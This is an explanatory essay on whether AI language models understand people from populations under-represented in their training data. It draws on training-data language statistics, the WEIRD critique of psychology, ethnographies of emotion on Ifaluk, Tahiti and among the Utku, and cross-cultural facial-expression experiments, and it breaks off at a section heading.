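# Which people AI models understand well enough to help, and how to measure it

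## What understanding a person well enough to help would require

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people use these chatbots for help with homework and with worries about health, money, marriage and grief. Developers train the models on text and human feedback, and some populations supply far more of both than others. Psychologists, anthropologists and computer scientists have therefore begun to ask whether the models understand the populations that supply less of it less well. Understanding a person here means correctly inferring what they feel, mean or need from what they say and do. A model can do this, or fail to, whether or not it has feelings.

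Suppose a woman types only this to a chatbot: "I am always tired these days and my chest is heavy. What can I take?" Heart disease, anaemia or a lung infection can cause tiredness and a heavy chest, so a useful reply has to take the possibility of physical illness seriously. The same words can also be an idiom of distress, a culture's usual way of expressing suffering. Her husband may have died, and people where she lives may speak of grief this way. She may have a word for sadness but would not use it to a stranger. She could also be both bereaved and ill. Her question is ambiguous too, since she may want the name of a medicine or somebody to tell her that she can rest. What she can do with any answer depends on things she did not mention, such as how far away the nearest clinic is and who in the household decides about money.

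A model that replies with only a crisis-line number and a paragraph about depression could miss heart failure, and one that replies with only a cardiac checklist could miss a death in the family. It should probably ask her a question or two, but choosing the questions requires some idea of the possible causes. A man who writes that he has felt depressed since his divorce and wonders whether therapy is worth the cost has already done most of the inferring himself. The less a person spells out, the more a model has to fill in from its training, and the more it could matter whose words it learned from.

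### Resemblance, knowledge, prediction and benefit

Studies of AI and culture often fail to distinguish four things a model might achieve. It might resemble a population, giving answers to a questionnaire similar to those people there give. It might state facts about the population correctly, such as what mourners wear or that many people in a region describe grief as a chest complaint. It might predict what a particular woman in that population feels or needs, as she would describe it if someone she trusted asked her properly. Or it might leave her better off by her own standard, which may differ from that of a researcher who gives her a depression scale. She may care less about her score than about being able to cook for her children again or keeping her troubles from the neighbours.

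Only prediction is understanding in the sense defined above, and it can be present or absent independently of the other three. A model could reproduce the average survey answers of Ghanaians perfectly and still make the same guess about every Ghanaian who wrote to it. A good foreign doctor may understand her patients well even though she resembles nobody in the village. Knowledge can even make predictions worse, as when a model has stored the fact that people from the woman's region express sadness through the body and rules out a heart problem on that basis. A correct prediction does not guarantee benefit, since a model may correctly identify grief and then recommend a therapist in a district that has none. Benefit can also come with very little understanding. "Have a doctor look at that today" is decent advice for almost anyone with a heavy chest, so a model that gives it to everybody will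 help some people it has not understood.

A result about resemblance, knowledge, prediction or benefit is weak evidence about the other three. Researchers measure resemblance when they compare a model's survey answers with a country's, and knowledge when they quiz the model about customs. Emotion tests and clinical case descriptions come closer to measuring prediction, provided the answer key comes from the people concerned and not from an outsider's guess about them. Experiments that change only the user's apparent identity show whether a model treats people differently, which could be a sign of understanding or of stereotyping. Measuring benefit requires a trial with real users. Anthropological fieldwork and experiments on emotion categories (the classes, such as anger or sadness, into which a language or culture sorts feelings) show how much people differ, and therefore how much a model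 could get wrong, but they don't test models.

### How developers make a language model, and who is missing

To develop an AI model, a company collects and filters an enormous amount of text, then adjusts a neural network until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result can continue any passage but is not yet much of an assistant. In later stages, people write sample answers, label examples and choose the better of two answers, and the company adjusts the network towards answers that earn good ratings. Machines now do part of this work too. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 model learned from about 10 trillion tokens, around 40 percent of which were generated by other AI models. This generated text presumably passes on whatever slant the older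 models had.

People generally have to be online to leave text on the web. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world, use the internet and that 2 billion do not. The rate is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. Access also varies within countries, and worldwide 82 percent of city dwellers are online, compared with 63 percent of rural people. Other people write about those who are offline in aid reports, news stories and ethnographies, but these accounts differ from what a person would write about their own bad week.

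People can also be online without being in the training text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, describes its data as a primary training source for many language models, usually after others have filtered it. Wilson and colleagues calculate that English accounts for about 42 percent of its pages but 18 percent of the world's speakers, while Arabic accounts for 0.7 percent of pages and 4.1 percent of speakers. (W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts websites instead of pages, puts English at 49.5 percent in August 2026.) Common Crawl's figures leave out most languages, because the program it uses to sort pages can identify only 160 of the world's roughly seven thousand.

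Developers then choose what to keep, and few publish the proportions of each language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates them by having each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages. This assumes that a model's unprompted text has roughly the same mix of languages as its training data. For Llama 2, whose developers did publish the proportions, the estimated ranking of languages agreed fairly well with the published one (a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

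| Share of text (percent) | Common Crawl sample | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.0 | 92.3 | 73.4 | 74.9 |
| Chinese | 4.1 | 2.6 | 22.8 | 3.1 |
| Spanish | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Japanese | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| All languages outside the web's top ten | 15.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

The bottom row holds Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and every other language outside the ten most common on the web. The proportions are estimates for small versions of models that anyone can download, and could be different in the strongest commercial models. Nigerians and Indians write a great deal of English, but filtering narrows the range of English text too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one widely used English collection leaned heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and United States news after its makers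 used lists of banned sites and words to remove pages. People seldom describe feelings such as a heavy chest in these kinds of text.

The feedback stage appears more international, but the ratings may not record the raters' own preferences. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, of whom 120 had labelled data, 33 had checked user preferences and 51 had worked directly for OpenAI. Africans do help make these models, but a worker who applies a client's guidelines to a thousand answers a week is not necessarily telling the client what she herself would find comforting.

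### The WEIRD critique of psychology

Psychology had a similar problem earlier. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) pointed out that researchers based claims about people in general on experiments with a narrow group, which the paper called WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). In a count of the leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, 68 percent of participants came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12 percent of the world's population. In the top journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Little had changed in a repeat of the count for 2014 to 2018, cited by Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023) in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*. The American share was 62 percent,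 and another 31 percent of participants came from other English-speaking and European countries.

Nobody seriously disputes that the sampling was narrow. Henrich and colleagues also made the bolder claim that WEIRD people are unusual, often falling at the extreme end of the human range, which would make them a poor guide to anybody else. They reviewed experiments on perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and several other subjects. In games where one player divides a sum of money with another, for example, Americans offered close to half, more than people in any of 14 small-scale societies.

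People who cite this claim tend to forget its limits. Henrich and colleagues expected humans everywhere to share a great deal of basic psychology, but they argued that the existing data could not show which parts. They deliberately left out emotional expressiveness, because researchers already expected it to vary, and mental illness, because work on it concentrates on unusual differences between individuals. The review therefore gives no direct evidence that a grieving woman in rural Kenya feels something that an American does not. It does give a reason to distrust what textbooks say on this point, and AI models are trained on those textbooks.

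*Many Labs 2*, a 2018 project involving many laboratories, repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. The results differed little between WEIRD samples and the rest, and the size of an effect depended more on which effect it was than on who took part or where. This is real evidence against the idea that psychology differs greatly between WEIRD people and everyone else, but it is less decisive than it looks. About half of the findings failed to replicate, and an effect that is close to zero everywhere can't vary much. The comparison was also exploratory, and it sorted all the samples into just two groups, which put very different societies together. Finally, the 28 findings came from the existing literature, and Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue that even an experiment on every living person would carry over the assumptions of the Western researchers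 who designed it, including the assumption that setting people test-like problems is the way to learn about minds.

Some of the original examples are now in doubt too. The best known is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. It seemed to fool Americans more than people who grow up without square rooms and corners. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, dispute the idea that growing up around corners explains the illusion. It also works with curved lines, and even with dots and no lines at all, as Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggested that players in the money games may have differed in how they understood the situation, and not in anything deeper. That distinction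 matters less for helping someone than for a theory of human nature, because a helper who mistakes how a person reads her situation will give her bad advice however similar their minds are.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that a model understands people less well the further they are from the populations it was trained on. Distance could mean how little text they have left behind, how much their language differs from English, or how much their survey answers differ from Americans'. These three often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one reduces the model's understanding.

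Results on related skills give it some support. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation into 29 languages, the average score rose with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86), from about 0.3 for Fijian, Quechua and Guarani to 0.88 for German. A model that garbles a sentence will not infer much from it about the person who wrote it, though translating the sentence and understanding that person are different skills.

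Takase and Honda found that scores on Japanese versions of general tests, such as school mathematics, rose with the total computation spent on training a model, in whatever language. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text in particular. A model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and plenty of Japanese in its training beat one with 32 billion and little Japanese on two of three such tests. The trend lines account for only a little over half of the variation, and the tests measure knowledge rather than prediction. But if working out what a tired woman needs is like mathematics, general progress in AI will let models do it for everyone, and if it is more like knowing about Japanese culture, general progress won't be enough.

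The view that understanding a person is like mathematics leads to the first rival hypothesis, that models understand everyone about equally well. People's emotional lives may be similar enough, and a capable model may learn enough from each person's own words, that any remaining gaps are errors in the tests. The correlation between cultural distance and how poorly models match a country's survey answers does not refute this, because it measures how closely models' answers resemble people's, not how well models understand them.

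The other rival hypothesis is that understanding varies, but for reasons that have little to do with distance. A taciturn farmer in Ohio may be harder to understand than a talkative student in Nairobi. Age, schooling, or willingness to describe the problem could matter more than nationality. A similar pattern appears in mathematics. Takase and Honda found that Google's Gemma 3 scored 84 percent in Swahili and 76 percent in Japanese on the same translated school problems. The web holds far more Japanese than Swahili, so the amount of text cannot explain the gap, but a fault in the Japanese version of the test might.

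Groups that are distant in one way but close in another could separate these hypotheses. Maltese has among the smallest shares of Common Crawl in *M-GATE* and yet scores about 0.74, perhaps because the European Union translates its laws into it. Its speakers in Malta live in a rich European democracy but have very little text in their language. Rural Kenyans who write in English use a language that models handle extremely well, but the training text seldom describes their lives from the inside. If models understand the Maltese well and the Kenyans badly, the problem lies with populations and not with languages. If they understand both well, the problem may lie mostly in the tests.

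## What anthropologists in the field report about emotions and other minds

If people's emotional lives were much the same everywhere, a capable model might understand a rural Kenyan from her English alone. Anthropologists have probably spent more time than anyone else studying whether this is so, usually by living with the people they write about. *Never in Anger* describes an Inuit family that Briggs lived with as an "adopted" daughter for seventeen months from the summer of 1963. She shared their iglu in winter and pitched her tent beside theirs in summer.

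A fieldworker typically arrives with a poor grasp of the language and a list of dictionary translations. Over the next year or two, she hears a mother say a word to a child, a neighbour say it about another neighbour, and a family say it at a funeral. Each time, she notes what had just happened and what everybody did next. When she tries the word, she gets it wrong, and people laugh, correct her or go quiet.

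Most fieldworkers also use more formal methods. Catherine Lutz, who worked on the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, collected definitions of 58 emotion terms, gave people cards to sort, interviewed adults and children about recent experiences and asked them to make up stories about pictures. Rubinstein (1989), an anthropologist at the University of Guam, reports in a review of her book *Unnatural Emotions* that Lutz learned most from listening every day as people talked with one another to make sense of events.

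### Thick description

Two boys each close the right eyelid. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but the two movements would look the same on film. A third boy may be making fun of the wink, or practising his imitation of it in front of a mirror. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) takes this example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, along with the terms "thin description" for an account of only the eyelid movements and "thick description" for an account of what the boys are doing.

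Geertz's own example is a story an informant told him in 1968 about the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Robbers killed two guests of a Jewish trader named Cohen and took his goods. A traditional trade pact entitled Cohen to several times the value of the goods, so he went with a friendly Berber sheikh and some armed men and seized the flock of the robbers' tribe. The tribesmen rode out to fight, saw who had taken the sheep, and agreed to pay five hundred of them in damages. Cohen and the Berbers understood the sheep as compensation, but when he drove them home, the French officers who had recently taken control of the area did not believe his story. They decided he was spying for rebels, jailed him and kept the sheep.

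The tired woman's message to a chatbot is a bit like the film of the eyelids, because knowing the language is not enough to tell what she means. Geertz quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that a visitor can master the language of a strange country and still not understand its people.

Geertz's thick description involves guessing at meanings, judging the guesses and drawing conclusions from the better ones, and it doesn't require mind reading. He wanted to be able to converse with Moroccans, not to become Moroccan or imitate them.

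### Love, sadness and anger on Ifaluk

Ifaluk lies in the western Caroline Islands, in Micronesia. When Lutz worked there, 430 people lived on half a square mile of land. Lutz explains in *Situation Based Emotion Frames and the Cultural Construction of Emotions* that the islanders did not separate emotion from thought and had no single word for either. They defined what English speakers would call emotion words by the situations in which people have the feeling. An islander might define a word as what you feel if your child dies, or if someone steals your bananas.

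Lutz translates *fago* as compassion, love and sadness together. According to Rubinstein's review, people feel it towards someone who is ill, dying or without relatives, and it includes the idea that one person's suffering automatically leads another person to care for them. Parents, elders and chiefs earn respect partly by showing it. Lutz connects the concept to life on an exposed atoll, where people survive a typhoon by sharing food.

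Suppose a woman on Ifaluk says that she feels *fago* for a cousin. A helper who translates this as sadness will comfort her and perhaps ask how long she has felt low. But the cousin is the one in trouble, and she may want to know how to get food to him. Her feeling may need no treatment, since people there regard it as a sign of maturity. A helper who translates *fago* as love could congratulate her, though the cousin may be dying.

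Undark's *A Psychologist Plumbs the Cultural Roots of Emotion* (2022) describes a similar case on the island of Simbo, where the fieldworker Dureau found that a mother's *taru*, or love, often had some sadness in it. When Dureau's daughter fell ill, a Simbo woman named Liza tried to comfort her with a story about her own young son, who had died of measles. Many Australian mothers would have taken the story as more of a warning than a comfort.

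*Song*, which Lutz translates as justified anger, is what people feel when somebody breaks a moral rule, even if nobody is harmed. The offender might spread false gossip, fail to share, or walk upright in front of the men's house, which is taboo. One islander also gave the example of a pig eating food she had just made, which fits this definition only if somebody should have been watching the pig. The islanders have a separate word, *ngush*, for frustration at having to follow a rule that they accept. Peaceful Societies, a website about societies with little violence, lists other words for annoyance at illness, at repeated small irritations and at disappointing relatives.

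*Morality, Domination and Understandings of "Justifiable Anger" among the Ifaluk* (Lutz, 1990) describes how gossip carries word of a person's *song* to the offender, who then becomes afraid of what the angry person may do. Because people anticipate this, they share their food and speak quietly. People mostly direct *song* at those ranked below them, chiefs at commoners and older people at younger ones, although people of low rank can also invoke it against an affront.

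An English speaker who hears that someone is angry may think first of a feeling that the person should control, and recommend slow breathing or a walk. That could be good advice for a man with a bad temper. But a woman who is *song* is claiming that somebody else did wrong. She probably needs the offender to put it right, or at least needs other people to agree that it was wrong. If the helper only calms her down, the wrong is left unaddressed.

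### Loss in Tahiti

Robert Levy studied Tahitians in the early 1960s, and his book about them is a founding work of ethnopsychology, the study of how people in different cultures explain the mind (Peaceful Societies, 2006). Tahitians felt the loss of people they loved, but they had no common word for sadness or grief. They spoke instead of feeling tired or ill. Gizmodo's *Can You Feel Something If You Don't Have a Word for It?* lists "sick" as one of the words they used. Levy called this hypocognition, a culture's lack of the words and ideas that would help people recognise and discuss an experience.

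An English speaker who takes "sick" literally may look for a fever that the man doesn't have. One who has read about Levy may tell him that he is really grieving, and could be right about the loss but still be giving him a category he has no use for. He may need company and less work for a few weeks, and saying he is "sick" may get him both.

Levy's interpretation assumes that loss produces something like sadness in Tahitians, whatever they call it. Lutz is less willing to assume this, since in her account cultural values help determine what people feel as well as how they describe it. A man who calls himself sick after a bereavement might then be having a somewhat different experience and describing it accurately. More observation would not easily settle the matter, because he would go quiet and stop working on either view. In both cases a helper should ask what has happened lately and still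 consider the fever.

Hypocognition also occurs outside Tahiti. Scientific American's *Unknown Unknowns* applies the concept to English speakers, who have a single general word for blue and so confuse its shades more easily. They presumably also miss something by having no word for *fago*. Gizmodo goes further and suggests that a missing word can do real damage to a person and a culture. Supporting that claim would require evidence that Tahitians recover from a loss less well than people who can name their grief, which a study of one society cannot provide.

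### Temper among the Utku

The family Briggs joined belonged to the Utku, a small group of Inuit living at the mouth of the Back River, northwest of Hudson Bay. The Utku thought an adult who lost her temper was no better than a baby or an animal, and by their standards Briggs lost hers fairly often.

The History of Emotions Blog's *What is anger?* describes the worst occasion. White fishermen had carelessly damaged one of the Utku's two boats and then asked to borrow the other, a canoe. Briggs believed Inuttiaq, the head of the family, did not want to lend it, and she angrily refused on his behalf. Inuttiaq overruled her and lent the canoe, and months of resentment and ostracism followed.

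Briggs may well have been right about what Inuttiaq wanted, since he had good reason to keep the canoe. She then said the angry thing he was too polite to say, as many North Americans would expect of a loyal friend. But he apparently needed her to keep her temper, even at some risk to the canoe. Her case shows again that a helper can correctly predict what a person wants and still do harm.

Somebody who knew only the English idea of anger could also have made the mistake of taking Inuttiaq's calm to mean that he did not mind, or of urging him to be more assertive and tell the fishermen how he felt. Much English self-help writing gives this advice, so a language model could easily offer it too.

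Briggs learned of her mistake because she had to keep living with the people she had offended. Someone a chatbot misreads can close the chat, and the developer may never find out.

### Opacity of mind

In some societies people avoid stating what another person thinks or feels. If you ask someone there why a neighbour left early, they may reply that only the neighbour knows. Anthropologists call this opacity of mind. *Cultural and Linguistic Anthropology and the Opacity of Other Minds* (Robbins and Rumsey, 2008) drew attention to reports of it from the Pacific.

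Such a reply could mean that the speaker cannot infer what other people think, believes that nobody can, or just considers it rude to say. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes societies in which people hold that one cannot know, or should not presume to know, another person's thoughts, so either of the last two explanations may apply. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes people who refrain from discussing mental states from people who report that they cannot infer them.

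A real inability to understand other minds is hard to believe in, because nobody could bargain, lie or comfort a child without some idea of what the other person was thinking. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and the Foundation for Psychocultural Research's *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Mind* describes how they study its emergence in children by testing whether a child can attribute a false belief to someone else. An adult who finds it rude to talk about other people's thoughts could do badly on any test that requires a spoken answer and still be a shrewd judge of people.

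It is harder to tell whether people avoid guessing at others' thoughts because they believe such guesses are worthless or because they consider them bad manners, since anyone who thinks them worthless will probably also find them annoying. One could watch what people do. If they hide food from a neighbour they expect to be envious, they are guessing at his thoughts, whatever they say about guessing. One could also check whether they will speculate about a stranger who can never hear of it. Manners that treat a person's thoughts as their own business would explain a refusal to speculate in public, but not in private among friends.

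Speculating about another person's feelings may also be worse than impolite. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes societies in which people think a witch's envious thoughts can enter someone's body and harm it. In those societies, saying "your cousin is probably jealous of you" comes close to accusing the cousin of assault.

The norm does not hold across the Pacific. Lutz found that people on Ifaluk constantly discussed their own and other people's emotions, and *song* could hardly work as it does if they didn't. A developer who taught a model that Pacific islanders dislike such talk would be wrong about the people of Ifaluk.

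Chatbots often begin a reply to a troubled user with a guess, such as "It sounds like you feel hurt." A correct guess may offend as much as a wrong one if the user considers it rude to say what someone else feels, and a user who believes that no one can know another person's mind may wonder how a machine could. Explaining a third person's behaviour is riskier still, because a confident account of why a sister-in-law stayed away may start a quarrel. A more cautious chatbot would ask what happened and what the user wants to do, and let the user name any feelings. It could still guess privately and use the guess to choose its questions.

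Many people elsewhere, however, want a listener to put their feelings into words and would find such a cautious helper cold. The ethnographers were also describing conduct between people, so a rule about what one villager may say of another might not apply to a machine.

### How much weight the fieldwork can bear

Most ethnographies rest on one observer's notes, and nobody can now ask Inuttiaq what he wanted. Geertz concedes much of this, calling ethnographic findings "not privileged, just particular". He also warns against trusting an account just because it is coherent, since swindlers and paranoiacs tell coherent stories too. The usual defence is that a long stay gives the fieldworker many chances to notice mistakes. Other specialists can also check an account. Rubinstein, who worked at a research centre for Micronesia, did not dispute Lutz's account of *fago*, which is some evidence for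 it, but much less than a second study of the island would provide.

Rubinstein asked whether Lutz was studying emotions or only talk about emotions, since people have feelings that they cannot put into words or that they keep to themselves. He also wanted more about how individuals work around their culture's ideals. Beatty's *Anger and Anthropology* illustrates the difficulty of telling emotions from talk about them with an example from Nias, an island in Indonesia. At weddings there, orators stamp their feet and declare that their side's hearts are hot, scorched or swollen. The orator is a designated spokesman who may have nothing at stake, and no one cares what he feels. When Beatty, then new to the island, asked a neighbour what one furious speech had been about, the neighbour said that the man was asking for more payment, which is often made in pigs.

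Beatty also saw a man arrive home to find his wife dead, after her two brothers had given her a herbal purgative. The man ran for a weapon, and his clansmen struggled with him for half an hour. Nobody named or discussed his anger, and in the following days Beatty saw only sorrow. A researcher collecting emotion words would have found plenty of anger at the weddings and none in that house. Language models learn mainly from words, so they could make the same error. But users also give a chatbot mostly words, and a chatbot helping people on Nias would benefit from knowing that a man who says his heart is scorched may be negotiating.

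Translating emotion words is also difficult. Lutz thinks that even "justified anger" is a misleading translation of *song*, because it suggests that the two terms cover the same situations. In a 1992 article, summarised in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Ifaluk*, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argued more generally that "anger" is as much a product of English as *song* is of Ifaluk, so neither word is a neutral name for a human emotion. Lutz suggests matching words by the situations in which people use them before comparing what the feelings are like. This helps, but someone still has to decide which situations count as the same.

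Translation can also make people look more different than they are. To show that Americans define anger by its bodily signs, Lutz cites a study by Joel Davitz in which 72 percent of 50 people ticked an item about rising blood pressure and 52 percent ticked one about clenched fists. But Davitz built his checklist from people's descriptions of being angry, whereas the islanders were explaining what a word means. Americans asked when people get angry might well have described situations too, such as someone jumping a queue. Lutz quotes an American textbook that defines anger as the illegitimate disappointment of legitimate expectations, which is fairly close to *song*. She also expects many groups of situations to be universal, and Rubinstein notes that she does not deny that emotion has a biological basis.

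Fieldworkers also have much more reason to write a chapter on *fago* than on a word that means exactly what "tired" means. Lutz, Levy and Briggs therefore provide good evidence that an English speaker can badly misjudge what somebody needs, and they explain how, but their work doesn't show how often this happens. Nor does it show whether two people on Ifaluk differ less from each other than either does from an American. Measuring these things would require asking many more people the same questions, which would lose some of the detail that makes the fieldwork useful.

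The fieldwork is also old. Briggs later published a large dictionary of the Utku's language as they spoke it when they were nomadic. Peaceful Societies suggests that the dictionary may help them preserve their culture, which implies that they could lose it. Most of the Tahitians Levy studied in the early 1960s have died, and their grandchildren can go online. The old accounts are still a good source of questions, such as whom a feeling is about and how other people are supposed to respond, but it is risky to treat them as facts about a living user. A model that had learned about the Utku from Briggs and little else might respond as if an Inuk teenager who writes that she is furious with her father doesn't mean it.

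## Experiments and language comparisons on whether emotion categories are shared

Psychologists have asked people in many societies the same questions about emotion, mostly using photographs of faces. In a typical experiment, researchers show a participant a photograph of a scowling man and check whether she thinks he is angry. Reading a scowl is a different skill from reading a message about a heavy chest, but these experiments test whether people everywhere sort feelings into the same categories. If people do, a model that learned the categories from Americans can use them for everybody.

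### Two theories of emotion

Basic emotion theory holds that evolution gave humans a small set of emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Each has its own facial expression, which other people recognise without having to learn it. The theory's best-known advocate is the American psychologist Paul Ekman. In *An argument for basic emotions*, Ekman (1992) recalls once believing that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant was enough to describe how emotions differ, and that people learn from their own society what a facial expression means. He gave up both beliefs because of his own experiments.

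The psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell think people construct emotions. In their view, the body supplies only simple feelings, which vary in valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated the body is). People turn these into anger or fear by applying concepts learned from others. A racing heart and an unpleasant feeling might become anger in a meeting and fear on a dark road. In a society with other concepts, they might become an emotion English has no word for.

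Both sides expect cultures to differ somewhat. Ekman attributes many of the differences to display rules, which the Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* defines as rules people learn while growing up about when, how and to whom to show emotion. According to a compromise called dialect theory, societies share the basic expressions but express them with local variations, so people read their own group best.

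Studies of people with little exposure to the West provide the clearest test, because American films may have taught anyone who has watched them what fear looks like. Basic emotion theory predicts that people with little exposure will match scowls to anger and gasps to fear about as reliably as Americans do. The theory of constructed emotion predicts that they will tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones but often disagree with Americans about which unpleasant emotion a face shows.

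Beating chance is not enough to confirm basic emotion theory, because people can do it without recognising any particular emotion. *Reading emotions from faces in two indigenous societies* (Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. Someone who guesses blindly among six emotion words is right one time in six. If she can see that a face shows an unpleasant, agitated state, she can narrow the choice to "afraid", "angry" and "disgusted", and guessing among those makes her right one time in three.

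### Ekman in New Guinea

In the late 1960s Ekman's team showed photographs of posed faces to people in several countries and asked them to pick an emotion from a short list, a method called forced choice. Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reprints the results. Nearly everyone recognised the happy face. For the frightened face, 88 percent of Americans picked fear, compared with 54 percent of the Fore of New Guinea who took the test in their own language and 40 percent of the Sadong of Borneo. More than half of that Fore group called the sad face angry.

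For a study published in 1971, Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen replaced the list with stories. Fore adults heard, for example, that a man's child had died and he felt very sad, and then picked the matching face out of three. They chose the expected face 69 to 100 percent of the time for happiness, anger, sadness and disgust, when guessing would have given 33 percent. The fear story was about someone alone in a house without weapons while a wild pig stood in the doorway. Adults chose the frightened face 64 to 87 percent of the time if neither of the other faces showed surprise, but only 28 to 52 percent of the time if one did. (A person who finds a wild pig in the doorway may of course be surprised as well.)

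Ekman also asked the Fore to pose expressions themselves, and Americans could often tell what they meant. *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior* (Ekman, 1972) was the final report to the US defence agency that had paid for the research. In it, Ekman wrote that his team had "conclusively settled" the matter, and he suggested using the results to teach soldiers how to read people from other cultures. Most emotion researchers still agreed with him about universal expressions in 2014, according to a survey that Crivelli and colleagues cite.

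The Fore had dealt with settlers and missionaries for years, so they were less isolated than this summary implies. Most of the stories also contained the emotion word. Richard Sorenson, who was on the expedition, later described interpreters talking with the participants in ways that may have steered them towards the expected answers. He also published almost identical figures for some of the same groups and said they came from people labelling the faces in their own words. Ekman denied having asked them to do this.

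### Sorting and pointing in Namibia and the Trobriand Islands

The Himba are semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) gave Himba participants 36 photographs of six people each posing six expressions, and asked them to put photographs of people who felt the same way in the same pile. Half the participants could make whatever piles they liked. The other half first heard the Himba words for anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness and neutral, which the experimenter repeated every six photographs.

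Himba participants who sorted the faces freely did not produce the six expected piles. Those who had heard the emotion words came closer, though their piles still differed a good deal from the Americans'. Hearing the words made the Americans' piles more standard too, which suggests that the categories are not obvious from the faces alone. When the experimenter asked what was in each pile, Americans used an average of 4.45 emotion words and the Himba 0.81.

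The Trobriand study used a simpler task. Crivelli and Jarillo had both learned the islanders' language and lived with local families, Jarillo for 21 months, so they had some of a fieldworker's advantages. They showed six photographs to each of 68 children and teenagers and asked them to touch the happy, sad, angry, frightened or disgusted face. The Trobrianders chose the expected face 32 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for 113 children in Madrid. The islanders did best with happiness, at 58 percent, and worse than guessing with anger, at 7 percent. Children also scored low in a similar experiment on an island off Mozambique, whether they saw photographs or video clips.

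The Trobrianders' answers still followed a pattern. When asked for the angry face, they most often chose the gasping one, which Americans and Spaniards call frightened. Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) argue in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* that islanders read this face as a threat. If so, a visitor who mistook a man's threat for fear and tried to reassure him could be in danger.

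### The Hadza study

The Hadza of northern Tanzania are of special interest because basic emotion theorists think facial expressions evolved among hunter-gatherers on the African savannah. The Hadza still got most of their food by hunting and gathering when Gendron and colleagues tested them in 2016. They are modern people, not relics of the Stone Age, but they should recognise the expressions if these are part of human nature.

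In the first experiment, 43 Hadza adults and 45 Americans looked at six posed faces and said in their own words what each person was feeling, a method called free labelling. The Hadza gave the expected emotion word or a synonym 24 percent of the time, and the Americans 73 percent. The results varied widely between faces.

| Posed face | Expected emotion | Hadza (percent) | Americans (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
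| Scowl | Anger | 67 | 69 |
| Smile | Happiness | 44 | 78 |
| Wide eyes | Surprise | 15 | 76 |
| Pout | Sadness | 12 | 76 |
| Wide-eyed gasp | Fear | 7 | 67 |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | 0 | 69 |

The Hadza called the scowl angry about as often as Americans did. But they also applied their word for anger to a quarter of the pouts, a fifth of the gasps and a sixth of the wrinkled noses, while Americans hardly ever used "anger" for any face except the scowl. So the Hadza word seems to cover more than "anger" does.

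The Hadza used words for mental states of any kind in 70 percent of their labels, and the Americans in 97 percent. The Hadza described what the person was doing in 49 percent of their labels, saying for example that the smiling man was laughing or that the man with wide eyes was looking at something. The Americans did this in 6 percent. Some labels described both a mental state and an action. Opacity of mind might be one reason for the difference. Vocabulary could be another, because Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary, whereas English has hundreds for emotion alone.

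The 24 percent figure probably understates how well the Hadza understand faces. Of those who saw the pout, 42 percent said the person was crying, which the researchers did not count as sadness. They had grounds for this, since people cry for many reasons and some of the Hadza gave the same answer for the wrinkled nose. But a neighbour who notices that someone is crying knows enough to ask why.

The second experiment used forced choice. Each participant heard a short story that included an emotion word and then chose between two faces. The faces differed in valence (such as a smile and a scowl), only in arousal (such as a scowl and a pout), or in neither (such as a scowl and a gasp). Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

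| How the two faces differed | Hadza (percent expected) | Americans (percent expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Valence and arousal | 80 | 90 |
| Valence only | 77 | 87 |
| Arousal only | 62 | 83 |
| Neither | 64 | 87 |

The Hadza did nearly as well as Americans when one face was pleasant and the other was not. When both were unpleasant, the Hadza did much worse, while the Americans' scores hardly changed. A difference in arousal between the faces did not help the Hadza. On the hardest trials, they chose the expected face 72 percent of the time for fear, 61 percent for anger and 59 percent for disgust, though the result for disgust could have been chance. Hadza who had been to school did better on fear, perhaps because they had learned there what a frightened face is supposed to look like.

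### Why the method changes the answer

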